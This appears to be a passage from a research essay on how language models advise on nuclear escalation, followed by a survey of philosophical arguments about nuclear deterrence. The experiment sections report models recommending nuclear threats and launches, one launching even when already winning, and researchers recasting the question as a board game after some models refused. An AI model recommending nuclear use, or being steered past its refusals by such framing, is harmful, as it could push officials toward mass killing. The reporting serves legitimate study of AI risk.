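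### A benchmark that separates threats from use

For a study by Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, two international relations specialists wrote 76 escalation scenarios and 75 about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each escalation scenario, the model advises a state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers put each of the nine nuclear-armed states in the role where it fitted, and asked eight models every question five times with the options in random order.

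In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. Gemini recommended threatening nuclear use if the strikes continued. It rejected a nuclear first strike as disproportionate and likely to start an uncontrollable exchange.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
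| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

Every model was far more likely to threaten than to strike. The experiments with people described earlier mostly asked about strikes alone, so this is unusually direct evidence that threats and strikes are chosen at different rates. Jensen and colleagues call the low rate of nuclear use consistent with the nuclear taboo, but a model may avoid the most extreme of five options for many reasons, including safety training. They also have no human answers to compare with the models'. The survey of officials described earlier can't provide that comparison because it used different scenarios.

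The state in the adviser's question made a large difference. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan, 17 percent for Russia and France, and just under 10 percent for the United States. GLM did so in 55 percent of its answers for North Korea. These differences could reflect prejudice absorbed from news coverage or real differences in doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Models may also be predicting what a state would do instead of advising what it should do. The benchmark can't separate these explanations.

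Adding pressure through the wording had less effect. The researchers inserted one sentence saying the situation threatened the state's survival and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together these increased the rate of nuclear threats and strikes by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. A version that mentioned a tactical strike had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

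The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. The inconsistency between runs is also a reason to be careful with Payne's results, which come from 21 games. If a model often changes its answer to a single question, a game of many moves could easily turn out differently when replayed.

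### Why the results are so far apart

Much of the gap between "95 percent" and "under 2 percent" comes from what each study counts. Payne's figure is the share of games in which a strike or strategic threat happened at least once, while the benchmark's is the share of individual answers. Games in his tournament averaged about 31 moves. If each move had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of games of that length would include at least one strike.

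Payne's figures also allow a rough estimate of the rate per move. The models took 28 actions worth 450 or more before the final turn, and at most 42 more on the final turns of the 21 games. That is at most 70 of roughly 650 moves, or about 11 percent. This rate is still several times the benchmark's, but it includes some threats and is far below 95 percent.

The benchmark also stops once the model has answered, so a model that recommends a nuclear threat isn't told whether the threat worked and doesn't have to choose what to do if it failed. In Payne's game, threats often failed and the opponent escalated, so on the next turn the models had to choose between carrying out the threat and backing down.

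Another explanation is that Payne's rules rewarded escalation. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post drafted with help from an AI model, argues that the models were following the rules rather than being hawkish, because territory decided the winner. The appendices largely support this. A more escalatory action wins territory, and so can lead directly to victory. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths and ruined cities don't lower a side's score. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn, so if only one side does, it can destroy the enemy's cities and win. Some scenarios also openly encouraged nuclear use, including one that said success required "decisive nuclear action".

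The scoring made nuclear weapons attractive, and the models took it into account. GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric" when it explained a set of nuclear strikes. But the scoring can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 let itself lose under the same rules in the open-ended games. The models also differed in how far they followed the scoring. Claude never chose all-out war in any game, although that option would have gained the most territory against an opponent that had not also chosen it.

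### A game in which launching always wins

A simpler experiment shows how strongly payoffs can influence a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise an invented country, Alpha, on the last move of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Launching destroys the opponent and wins immediately, without any risk of retaliation, and the instructions say that Alpha's leaders expect to win. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game.

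The table gives launch rates for six of the models, first in English and then in Japanese. Alpha is either losing badly, level with its opponent, or so far ahead that it will win without launching.

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% / 93% | 83% / 93% | 100% / 87% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
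| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |

Some models used the weapon only when they were losing. In the English runs, Opus launched 90 percent of the time when it was losing and never otherwise, while GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it had already won.

The effect of Japanese depended on the language the model reasoned in. When Touchent gave Sonnet an English prompt and told it to write its analysis in English, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs in which it was already winning. When Touchent kept the English prompt but told it to write its analysis in Japanese, the rate fell to 37 percent. The prompt never mentioned civilians or ethics, but Sonnet often brought up the moral cost of a launch when it reasoned in Japanese. In the English runs with no instruction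 about language, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 where it did not. This doesn't prove that moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produced the reasoning and the decision together.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much depends on the design.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's role | What a strike brings | Result |
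|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real state, one answer | Nothing specified | Nuclear use in under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader of an invented state, up to 40 turns | Territory, with possible retaliation | Tactical threshold on 1 of 6 sides |
| Payne, with deadline | Same, up to 20 turns | Territory, with no retaliation after the last turn | Tactical threshold on 8 of 8 sides |
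| Touchent, in English | Adviser in a board game, last move | Certain victory, with no retaliation | Launch in 100% of runs |

Its willingness to use nuclear weapons rose as a strike became more rewarding and less dangerous, though several other features also changed between the experiments. The bargaining models described earlier assume roughly the same about governments. DeepSeek V3.2 shows a similar contrast, using nuclear weapons in fewer than 1 percent of its benchmark answers and in at least 83 percent of its runs in Touchent's game. Describing either model as hawkish or restrained therefore makes little sense without stating the rules of the experiment.

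Other researchers have found less escalation than Payne did. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players manage a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson had expected escalation after reading Rivera's and Payne's work, so they raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

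Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, says that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real crises. He supplies his own model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then runs more concrete scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these runs, nuclear use tends to occur when a side is about to lose the conventional war, not when its state is about to collapse, and it usually stays limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model supplied with lessons from wargames may simply repeat them.

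### From experiments to deployed systems

The most immediate use of models is as advisers. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already help shape human strategists' discussions. Axios reports that the American military used Claude during its January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, and that Elon Musk's company xAI has agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems.

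Neither Payne's game nor the benchmark tested a system of that kind. Both used general models under instructions the researchers had written, and developers have since released newer models. A ministry would add its own instructions, documents and software, and Jensen and colleagues warn that each system may behave differently and needs its own tests. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple steps that users can take without technical skill substantially reduced the escalation seen in earlier work.

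An adviser also has to interpret the other side's threats. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave models the news available at eleven moments early in the 2026 war in the Middle East and asked what would happen next. The models often reasoned well about military and economic constraints but were less reliable on political signalling and situations with many parties. That is a serious weakness in a nuclear crisis, where the adviser may have to judge whether a vague warning is a bluff.

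Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues measured what officials do with a model's advice. An official might ignore a recommendation to make a nuclear threat, or treat it as an expert opinion and pass it on. The official might also not realise that the model could easily have given different advice. On 24 percent of the benchmark's escalation prompts, a model asked the same question five times recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

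## Whether it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do

Governments, like the language models in these experiments, threaten nuclear attack far more readily than they carry one out. That looks like a point in their favour. But a well-known moral argument condemns the threat along with the strike, even if the threat works and nobody is hurt. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, sets it out in three steps:

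1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways a state has to threaten in order to deter.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. Credible nuclear deterrence requires a conditional intention to use the weapons in those ways.

If all three are true, nuclear deterrence is wrong. McMahan calls this the Deontologist's Argument because it treats the intention as wrong in itself rather than because of its consequences. He opposed nuclear deterrence but thought this argument was a bad reason to oppose it.

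### What would make the strike wrong

The first step usually relies on two rules from just war theory. Discrimination forbids intentionally killing noncombatants, and proportionality forbids force whose expected harm outweighs the good it is meant to achieve. A punitive strike on a city breaks the rule of discrimination, while a strike on a remote military base might break neither rule.

A tactical strike on an army near inhabited villages is harder to classify. Some writers say anyone who chooses such a weapon is aiming at the villagers' deaths. Others say the deaths are unintended, because the attacker would be just as satisfied if the villages were empty. McMahan does not settle this question, but he argues that nearly every use of nuclear weapons that strategists seriously consider would break at least one rule, by killing too many people directly or by risking escalation.

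The rule about noncombatants came up early in debates about the bomb. In 1956 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe tried to stop Oxford from giving Harry Truman an honorary degree, arguing that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. Christopher Tollefsen's essay in the magazine *Plough*, written after the war in Ukraine revived fears of nuclear war, begins with her protest.

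*The Logic of Deterrence*, by the philosopher Anthony Kenny (1985), responds to what he considers the best moral defence of the deterrent, that a state could threaten to hit only armies, transport and command posts, and accept civilian deaths as a side effect. Kenny answers with casualty estimates. A British government exercise in 1980 assumed that bombs hit five targets around the edge of London but none fell on the inner city. A study of the consequences estimated that five million people in the London area would die within two months. Kenny expected a "limited" attack on the Warsaw Pact to kill tens of millions. He accepts that some uses could be legitimate in the abstract, such as nuclear depth charges against submarines, but nobody claims that threatening those alone would deter a superpower.

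### Threats and intentions

The second step could have used a simpler principle, that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. That principle would make it wrong even to bluff about such an act, while the principle about intentions would not. Bulganin's letter during the Suez crisis, for example, hinted at rocket attacks that Moscow did not mean to carry out, so it was wrong under the principle about threats but not under the one about intentions. McMahan thinks it would be absurd to reject a policy of pure bluff just because it involved deceit, so he builds the argument on intentions.

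The philosopher Gregory Kavka had already named this second principle the wrongful intentions principle. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) gives three reasons it seems obviously true. We think a man who sets out to commit murder, and fails only because his victim has a heart attack first, is as bad as a murderer. We think someone who drops a wicked plan has corrected a fault. And we often treat planning an act as the beginning of doing it. Making the intention conditional doesn't seem to make it less wrong. If I resolve to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, and he happens not to, I am about as bad as if he had insulted me and I had killed him.

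Kenny argues that a condition can make an intention permissible only if it would make the act itself permissible. I may intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, because a conviction would make it permissible to imprison him, but I may not intend to imprison him whatever happens. No condition makes it permissible to massacre civilians, so even a conditional intention to massacre them is wrong.

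Criminal law partly supports the view that a conditional intention to do wrong is itself wrong. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) discusses *Holloway v. United States*, a case about carjackers who meant to hurt drivers only if the drivers resisted. Like a government making a nuclear threat, the carjackers would have preferred not to shoot. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that their intent was only conditional, though other courts have accepted that defence for certain crimes.

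Kenny also considers an argument attributed to the theologian Gerard Hughes. Suppose I have a duty to prevent some disaster, and I can be sure of preventing it only by intending to do something immoral if it happens. Can the intention still be immoral? Bishop B. C. Butler replied that nobody can intend to do something he is certain he will never have occasion to do. If deterrence were certain to succeed, there would be no wrongful intention, but its success isn't certain. Kenny calls this reply decisive.

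It doesn't cover everything, because a person can be disposed to do something without ever expecting to do it. Pruss (2025), in *Nuclear deterrence, part I*, asks whether a leader may acquire a disposition to all-out retaliation if it is morally certain that the disposition will prevent the attack. He assumes that the retaliation would be wrong. He used to think that acquiring the disposition was wrong too, but now thinks the matter is more complicated.

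### Kavka's special deterrent situation

Kavka accepts that the principle is very plausible and argues that it is nevertheless false. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening retaliation, and whose rival would probably find out if it were bluffing. The nation also knows that if the attack came, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. A defender is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

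1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people.
2. That intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the threatened punishment would both do enormous harm, in roughly equal amounts or with the punishment doing less.
4. If the offence happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the punishment.

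He then adds the moral assumption that when the stakes are extremely high, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, even if other moral considerations count against it. He limits this to cases where the aim is to avert great harm, where people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, and where the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. The last limit is meant to make the assumption acceptable to people who think that deliberately killing the innocent is always wrong, since forming an intention kills no one and, in this situation, will probably never lead to killing.

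Invented numbers show how the conclusion follows. Suppose that without the intention there is a 10 percent chance of an attack that kills 100 million people, so the expected number of deaths is 10 million. With the intention, the chance of attack falls to 1 percent, but retaliation would kill another 100 million if an attack came, so the expected number is 2 million. The nation runs a 1 percent risk of committing a massacre and reduces expected deaths by four-fifths. By Kavka's assumption, it should form the intention, even though carrying it out would be wrong by his fourth condition.

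The first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, which contradicts the wrongful intentions principle.

The result depends heavily on how likely an attack would be without the threat. If the chance were 1.5 percent instead of 10, expected deaths without the intention would be 1.5 million, and forming the intention would make things worse. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka rewrote his third condition to require that a weighing of harms and probabilities substantially favour the intention, which excludes this case. He also extended his moral assumption to cases where nobody can calculate reliable probabilities. The argument needed this change to apply to real governments, since there is no record of the attacks that deterrence prevented.

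Kavka explains the paradox by two unusual features of deterrent intentions. An intention normally matters because of the act it produces, so it makes sense to judge the two together. But an intention can also have what he calls autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone carries it out. For example, an enemy who detects an intention to retaliate may decide not to attack. A deterrent intention is also "self-stultifying", because if it succeeds, it prevents the situation in which anyone would act on it. Someone may want to have such an intention without wanting to carry it out.

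### The prison of virtue

Kavka's second paradox is that a good and rational person can't form the intention that it would be right to form. A good person treats conclusive moral reasons against an act as conclusive reasons not to do it, and a rational person's intentions follow her view of the reasons. Someone who is both therefore can't intend to retaliate while seeing that she ought not to. She could promise herself to do it, but that would only be trying to form the intention. A vengeful person who didn't care about innocent deaths could form it easily. The paradox contradicts the natural idea that the right act is the one a good person would do.

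The third paradox follows from the first two. If the defender ought to intend to retaliate but can't form that intention with her present character, she may have reason to corrupt herself. Strategists had suggested handing retaliation to a machine or to people with a stronger desire for revenge. Kavka adds that she could hand it to her own future self, by undergoing re-education in the hope of caring less about innocent people and more about revenge.

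The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of a justified sacrifice of moral integrity makes no sense, because if the act is justified, the person's integrity is intact. Kavka answers that people can lose their virtue without first doing anything wrong, by starting a process that later makes them worse. He compares a person who refuses to corrupt herself and lets the disaster happen, one who corrupts herself, and one who sincerely tries to but fails. Kavka thinks we admire the last one most.

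Real leaders are unlikely to train themselves to be vengeful, but Kavka has another version of the third paradox, about someone who already intends to retaliate and wonders whether to reform. If losing the intention would invite an attack, it may be wrong for her to become a better person. He suggests the Cold War powers may have been in this position.

In 1978 Kavka saw no entirely satisfactory solution. By 1987 he had reduced the first paradox to three claims that cannot all be true: retaliation would be wrong, forming the intention to retaliate is permissible, and the wrongful intentions principle holds. Kenny rejects the claim that forming the intention is permissible. The philosopher David Gauthier rejects the equivalent of the first claim in terms of rationality, arguing that it can be rational to carry out the threat. Kavka rejects the wrongful intentions principle as it stands and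 makes an exception for intentions like these. He still thinks the intention is bad and that anyone who has it has a moral defect, but he denies that forming it must be wrong.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agrees with Kavka about such cases but denies that real nuclear deterrence is one of them.

### Who bears the threatened harm

Kavka's critics offered counterexamples. James Sterba described a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman hopes not to shoot and probably won't have to, but his intention is plainly wrong. Douglas Lackey described a man who resolves to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets, knowing that he will probably never meet one.

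Kavka replies that neither man is trying to prevent a grave injustice, and he changes the stories so that both are. In his version of the first, you stole the money from the gunman, who needs it for an operation to save his child's life. In his version of the second, the man's family will massacre members of the minority if any of them approaches him, and the only reliable way to keep them away is to be ready to spit. In these versions, the intention no longer seems clearly wrong.

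But the altered cases also change who is at risk. The gunman now threatens a thief, and the man ready to spit would insult people whose lives he is trying to save. A nuclear threat is aimed mostly at people who have done nothing wrong and whom it does little or nothing to protect.

In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) had already allowed for both kinds of case. He thinks a threat of otherwise forbidden harm can be justified if the people at risk have been warned, can avoid the harm, and would be at fault for bringing it about. One of his examples is announcing that drunk drivers will have to pay into a fund for accident victims. He thinks a threat can also be justified if it gives the person threatened the best chance of escaping something worse. On his view, once a threat is justified in either way, carrying it out needs no separate moral justification. So Dworkin can accept both of Kavka's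 altered examples and still reject nuclear deterrence.

Soviet civilians fit neither exception. They could not stop their government from attacking, and the United States could have removed the danger of American missiles by disarming. They might have gained if nuclear weapons prevented a conventional war that would have killed just as many of them, but Dworkin doubts that anyone had evidence for this. He adds that a government should not impose risks on people for their own good when they have no control over that government.

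Kavka thinks this sets the standard too high. Quarantine harms the people confined, and cars endanger people who don't drive, but we accept both because the benefits to others are large enough. Quarantine is a doubtful comparison, though, because the people confined are the source of the danger, unlike a child in Moscow during the Cold War.

### Means and side effects

Dworkin's central claim is that it matters whether a policy works by endangering civilians. He compares six policies, two of which involve imaginary technology.

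| Policy | What the state is prepared to do | Dworkin's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Retaliate if attacked | Wrong |
| Bluff | Nothing, having secretly decided never to fire | Permissible |
| Retaliation machine | Let a machine retaliate, with no chance to change its mind | Wrong |
| Mere possession | Undecided, and openly so | Doubtful |
| Autoretaliator | Deflect half of the incoming missiles onto enemy cities it has chosen | Wrong |
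| Bounce-back | Send half of the incoming missiles back to wherever the enemy fired them from | Permissible |

If the enemy's launch sites are near its cities, the last two devices could kill equally many civilians. Dworkin distinguishes them by asking what each state would do if those civilians became safer. A state relying on the autoretaliator would have to aim at the new settlements if the enemy dispersed its population, because the state's plan works by putting people in danger. A state with the bounce-back device wouldn't need to change anything if the enemy moved its launch sites to a desert, because its plan doesn't depend on the civilian deaths it foresees.

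Kavka accepts that the two states have different values but doubts that this difference makes one policy wrong. He argues that a person may throw a stick of dynamite out of a window to avoid serious injury, even if it might hurt passers-by. By Dworkin's test, however, the dynamite case resembles the bounce-back device, because the person would escape just as well if the street were empty.

Dworkin also says that nobody would accept an institution that deliberately killed as many people as car accidents do. Kavka answers that we accept the family, although parents deliberately injure many children each year. This is a poor answer too, because families don't produce their benefits *by* injuring children. A threat against cities does work by endangering the people in them, so neither example undermines Dworkin's distinction. The remaining dispute is whether the distinction is important enough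 to outweigh a large reduction in the chance of war.

### Bluffing and staying undecided

The third step of the argument fails if a state can deter without intending to retaliate. Kavka admits that bluffing is usually a promising strategy. Ellsberg's critical-risk formula supports him, because it shows that complying can make sense for a target even if it is almost sure the threat is empty. A president who had privately decided never to fire could therefore still deter, as long as nobody else could rule out that he would. Dworkin sees nothing wrong with such a president. The president would have to lie to his subordinates, but Dworkin says that lying is not always wrong, and the bluff would put nobody in danger of nuclear attack by the president's own country.

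A leader could also leave the decision open. Kenny concedes that a deterrent requires only that leaders haven't ruled out using the weapons, not that they firmly intend to. He doesn't think this makes their position morally better, because if massacre is absolutely forbidden, no one may keep it as an option, and being willing to commit it is as wrong as intending to.

Kenny then looks for a more innocent version of deterrence. He argues that a state's power to destroy an enemy is what frightens it, whatever the state says it would do, and that there may be nothing wrong with merely having that power. But a government has this power only if everyone in the chain of command is prepared to give or carry out an order to kill millions.

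Stein records in *The Council and the Bomb* that a protester at a 1962 official secrets trial asked Air Commodore Magill of the Royal Air Force whether he would press the button. Magill answered, "If the circumstances demanded it, I would." In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987) conclude that nuclear deterrence is unjustifiable. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they reject the defence that the threat is a bluff because the policy needs many people, including the crews of Britain's Polaris submarines, to intend the killing of innocent people if circumstances demanded it.

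McMahan agrees that not everyone in the chain of command can be bluffing. If every officer were bluffing or undecided, an enemy would soon find out. Politicians also couldn't run for office on a promise to bluff. Voters who support nuclear deterrence therefore authorise someone to intend to carry out the threat, even if they hope that the president doesn't.

Dworkin replies that officers intend only to obey orders, not to retaliate. That may be a fair description of a supply officer, but it is strained for a missile crew, whose main duty is to carry out a single, well-rehearsed order. Kenny thinks this readiness in peacetime matters more than it did in earlier wars, when a cabinet had months to reconsider. A president might have less than thirty minutes, so what officers are prepared to do beforehand could largely determine what happens.

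Kavka considers two policies that try to avoid the wrongful intention. Under "Scrupulous Retaliation", a state plans to hit only military and economic targets far from cities. If it announces this plan, the enemy can move its most valuable assets into cities. If it keeps the plan secret, missile crews will still believe that they may have to destroy cities, so the policy will ease only the leaders' consciences. Under "No Intention", leaders don't decide how to respond until an attack comes. Kavka worries that either policy might fail against a reckless opponent and could then leave enemy civilians in more danger, though he admits that nobody knows whether this would happen.

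He also doubts that the *state* would lack an intention just because its leaders were undecided. On his account, a group intends to do something in certain circumstances if it is able to do it, has plans for doing it, and would probably carry them out. Its members may privately want something else. Suppose every officer secretly opposes retaliation but thinks all the others support it. If war came, enough of them would probably go along for the missiles to be launched, so the state intends to retaliate although none of its members does.

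By the same test, a state with undecided leaders intends to retaliate if they would probably give the order. If one leader has sole control of the weapons and is determined not to carry out the threat, the state does not intend to retaliate, even if its missile crews are ready to fire. The third step therefore depends partly on who is in office and how reliably that person controls the weapons. The survey of officials described earlier suggests a government could not safely assume that its undecided advisers would choose restraint.

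### McMahan's objection

McMahan accepts the first step for the sake of argument and the third for existing governments. He attacks the second by asking whether the ban on wrongful intentions is absolute. If it isn't, a defender of deterrence can say that the intention is bad but worth having to prevent a war. The argument then can't show that deterrence is wrong without estimates of the consequences.

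McMahan thinks the ban has an absurd implication if it is absolute. He reasons that because absolute prohibitions allow no exceptions, breaking one must be as wrong as breaking any other. Successfully deterring a war would then be as wrong as destroying a city, although the consequences would be much less terrible. He suspects that even the argument's supporters don't believe this. The philosopher Barrie Paskins, for example, called the Western deterrent immoral but recommended deep cuts instead of immediate abolition, though he would hardly have recommended a gradual end to bombing cities. He compared the West to a man who ought to end an affair but whose mistress might kill herself if he did so abruptly.

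Dworkin convincingly answers the charge of equal wrongness by pointing out that two acts can both be forbidden even though one is much worse. Someone who had to fire a pistol at a baby should choose one with five bullets over one with six, but he may not fire either if he has any other choice.

This doesn't help with McMahan's next objection, which concerns two imaginary countries facing the same nuclear enemy. Sinceria's leaders fully intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have read the Deontologist's Argument and deliberately leave the decision open, though they know they might fire under pressure. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack Incertia. To use invented figures, since McMahan gives none, suppose Sinceria has a 1 percent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 5 percent chance and would retaliate half the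 time. Sinceria then has a 1 percent chance of committing a massacre, and Incertia has a 2.5 percent chance. Under the Deontologist's Argument, Sinceria is wrong to intend retaliation and Incertia avoids that charge, even though Incertia is more likely to commit the massacre.

Kenny would condemn Incertia's policy, because he condemns willingness as well as intention. The example doesn't refute his version of the principle, but that version still can't explain why the policy seems *worse*.

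McMahan's other example is a head of state who alone can release the weapons, is certain that he never would, and can keep this secret. By pretending that he would, he would probably save millions of lives without any risk of killing anyone. The officers below him would still have the forbidden intention, so the argument implies that his policy is wrong. McMahan thinks the leader would have a duty to bluff. Dworkin agrees that the bluff is permissible and uses his claim about obedient officers to avoid condemning it. Anyone who rejects that claim, as Kenny does, has to say that the leader should expose his country to a probable nuclear attack rather than let his officers have a wrongful intention that nobody will ever act on.

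Both examples suggest that people object to deterrence mainly because it might lead their country to commit mass murder. McMahan therefore replaces the second step with the principle that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong to support a policy under which others may do it in one's name. He compares building a nuclear arsenal to a man with a violent temper buying a gun. Citizens of real democracies can't be sure that their leaders are bluffing, so they have a strong reason to oppose deterrence, whatever the leaders privately intend.

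Unlike the original argument, this one can be outweighed. McMahan allows that keeping deterrence may be permissible if abandoning it would have much worse consequences. That brings him closer to Kavka than their disagreement over deterrence suggests, since both now need to know how likely nuclear use is with and without the threat. They would still weigh the answer differently. Kavka counts both the deaths that one's own government causes and those it fails to prevent, while McMahan gives citizens a special reason not to risk deaths that their own government would cause. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye 2023) also makes risk central. Nye accepts that a deterrent needs some prospect of use, but he warns that weapons that are too easy to use could have highly immoral consequences. He judges deterrence by its intentions, means and consequences together.

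## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

Most philosophers in the moral debate agree that destroying enemy cities after deterrence has failed would be wrong. It also looks irrational. Kenny argues that a country that has suffered a nuclear attack would have no reason to strike back, even if it cared only about itself. An enemy that knew this would have nothing to fear. Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, describes the apparent result that fully rational governments can't make sensible use of deterrence.

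Here, an act counts as rational if it serves the agent's aims, good or bad, at least as well as any alternative. Whether it is rational to carry out a failed threat is a puzzle only in cases like Kavka's special deterrent situation, where only a sincere intention to retaliate will deter and retaliation would do nothing but harm. As David Lewis points out in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, there may be ordinary reasons to retaliate if it would do some good, such as destroying missiles the enemy has not yet fired.

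### Gauthier's argument

In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), Gauthier argued that a leader in the hard case should retaliate. A short calculation shows why the intention is attractive. The leader most wants to avoid an attack, and if one comes, she would rather not add to the destruction. Let no attack be worth 1 to her, an attack without retaliation u, and an attack with retaliation 0, where u lies between 0 and 1. Let the chance of attack be q if she doesn't intend to retaliate and p if she does. Her expected outcome is

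(1 − q) + qu without the intention, and

1 − p with it.

Forming the intention therefore pays if 1 − p > 1 − q + qu, which rearranges to

(q − p)/q > u.

The fraction on the left is the proportion by which the intention reduces the risk of attack. If the intention cuts the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, a reduction of three-quarters, and u = 0.5, the leader can expect 0.95 with the intention and 0.90 without it. If it cut the risk only to 12 percent, she could expect 0.88 with the intention and would do better without it.

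Suppose she forms the intention and the enemy attacks anyway. Retaliating gives her 0, and holding back gives her 0.5. Forming the intention was her best option before the attack, but carrying it out is now the worse of her two options.

Gauthier concluded that she should carry it out. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the core of the argument in three steps:

1. It is rational to form the intention, because doing so gives the best expected outcome.
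2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something that it would be irrational to do.
3. Retaliation must therefore be rational, even though it makes things worse.

On Gauthier's view, whether an act is rational depends on whether the intention behind it was rational. The leader may reconsider if her circumstances have changed in a way she didn't foresee, or if she had no good reason to form the intention. The attack is not an unforeseen change, because she allowed for a 5 percent chance of it when she formed the intention, so she would launch.

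Vorobej used Gauthier's argument to reach the opposite conclusion. The best disposition before an attack is a readiness to retaliate, but once the attack has happened, it is a readiness to hold back. If rational acts are those that follow from the best disposition, a leader who can still change her mind should do so and hold back. Retaliating is then irrational, and by Gauthier's second step, so is intending to retaliate.

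Gauthier answered that this objection counts the harm of retaliation twice, because the leader had already included it in her original calculation. MacIntosh rejects this answer because the original figure of 0.95 combined a 95 percent chance of peace with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and once the missiles have landed, the chance of peace is gone and she has only the catastrophe left to weigh.

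Gauthier could avoid Vorobej's objection if the leader were unable to change her mind. Brams and Kilgour think his calculation makes sense only if prior commitments guarantee retaliation. But then it is doubtful that the leader chooses to retaliate after the attack. MacIntosh compares her to a poisoner who repents after the victim has drunk the soup, when there is no antidote. The poisoner killed freely and deliberately, but did not choose to kill while weeping at the victim's bedside. Similarly, it may have been rational for the leader to make an irreversible commitment even if it is not rational for her to want the missiles launched.

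### Judging the intention and the act separately

Lewis accepts that forming the intention to retaliate can be right but denies that this makes retaliating right. Gauthier had said that nobody could consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it required. Lewis answers that the two judgements are consistent because they concern different acts, forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow. In the example, forming the intention raises the leader's prospects from 0.90 to 0.95, while retaliating lowers them from 0.5 to 0. She should therefore form the intention but not retaliate, though forming it may unfortunately cause her to retaliate.

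The judgements are harder to separate when they concern one person. If American deterrence really did depend on an intention to take useless revenge, the president and the missile crews would be protecting their country in the best way available, but they would also be ready to commit a massacre when they had no country left to defend. Lewis had some sympathy for vengefulness, which he thought was inseparable from loyalty to one's own people. But he regarded the Soviet population as mainly victims of the government that would have ordered the attack, so most of the vengeance would fall on the wrong people.

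Such a person would be "benefactor and fiend in one", and Lewis sees no need for an overall verdict. He compares this person to a Nazi who rigorously follows his conscience when it tells him to murder. One can recognise the man's sense of duty and detest what he takes his duty to be, without combining the two judgements. Only a last judgement would require an overall verdict, because it has to send the whole person to heaven or hell.

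This seems the right reply to Gauthier's charge of inconsistency. It gives clear advice to a leader who still has a choice after the attack, which is to hold back if retaliation would serve no purpose. But a leader who accepts Lewis's advice already knows, when she makes the threat, what she ought to do if deterrence fails, and that knowledge may prevent her from sincerely intending to retaliate.

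### The toxin puzzle

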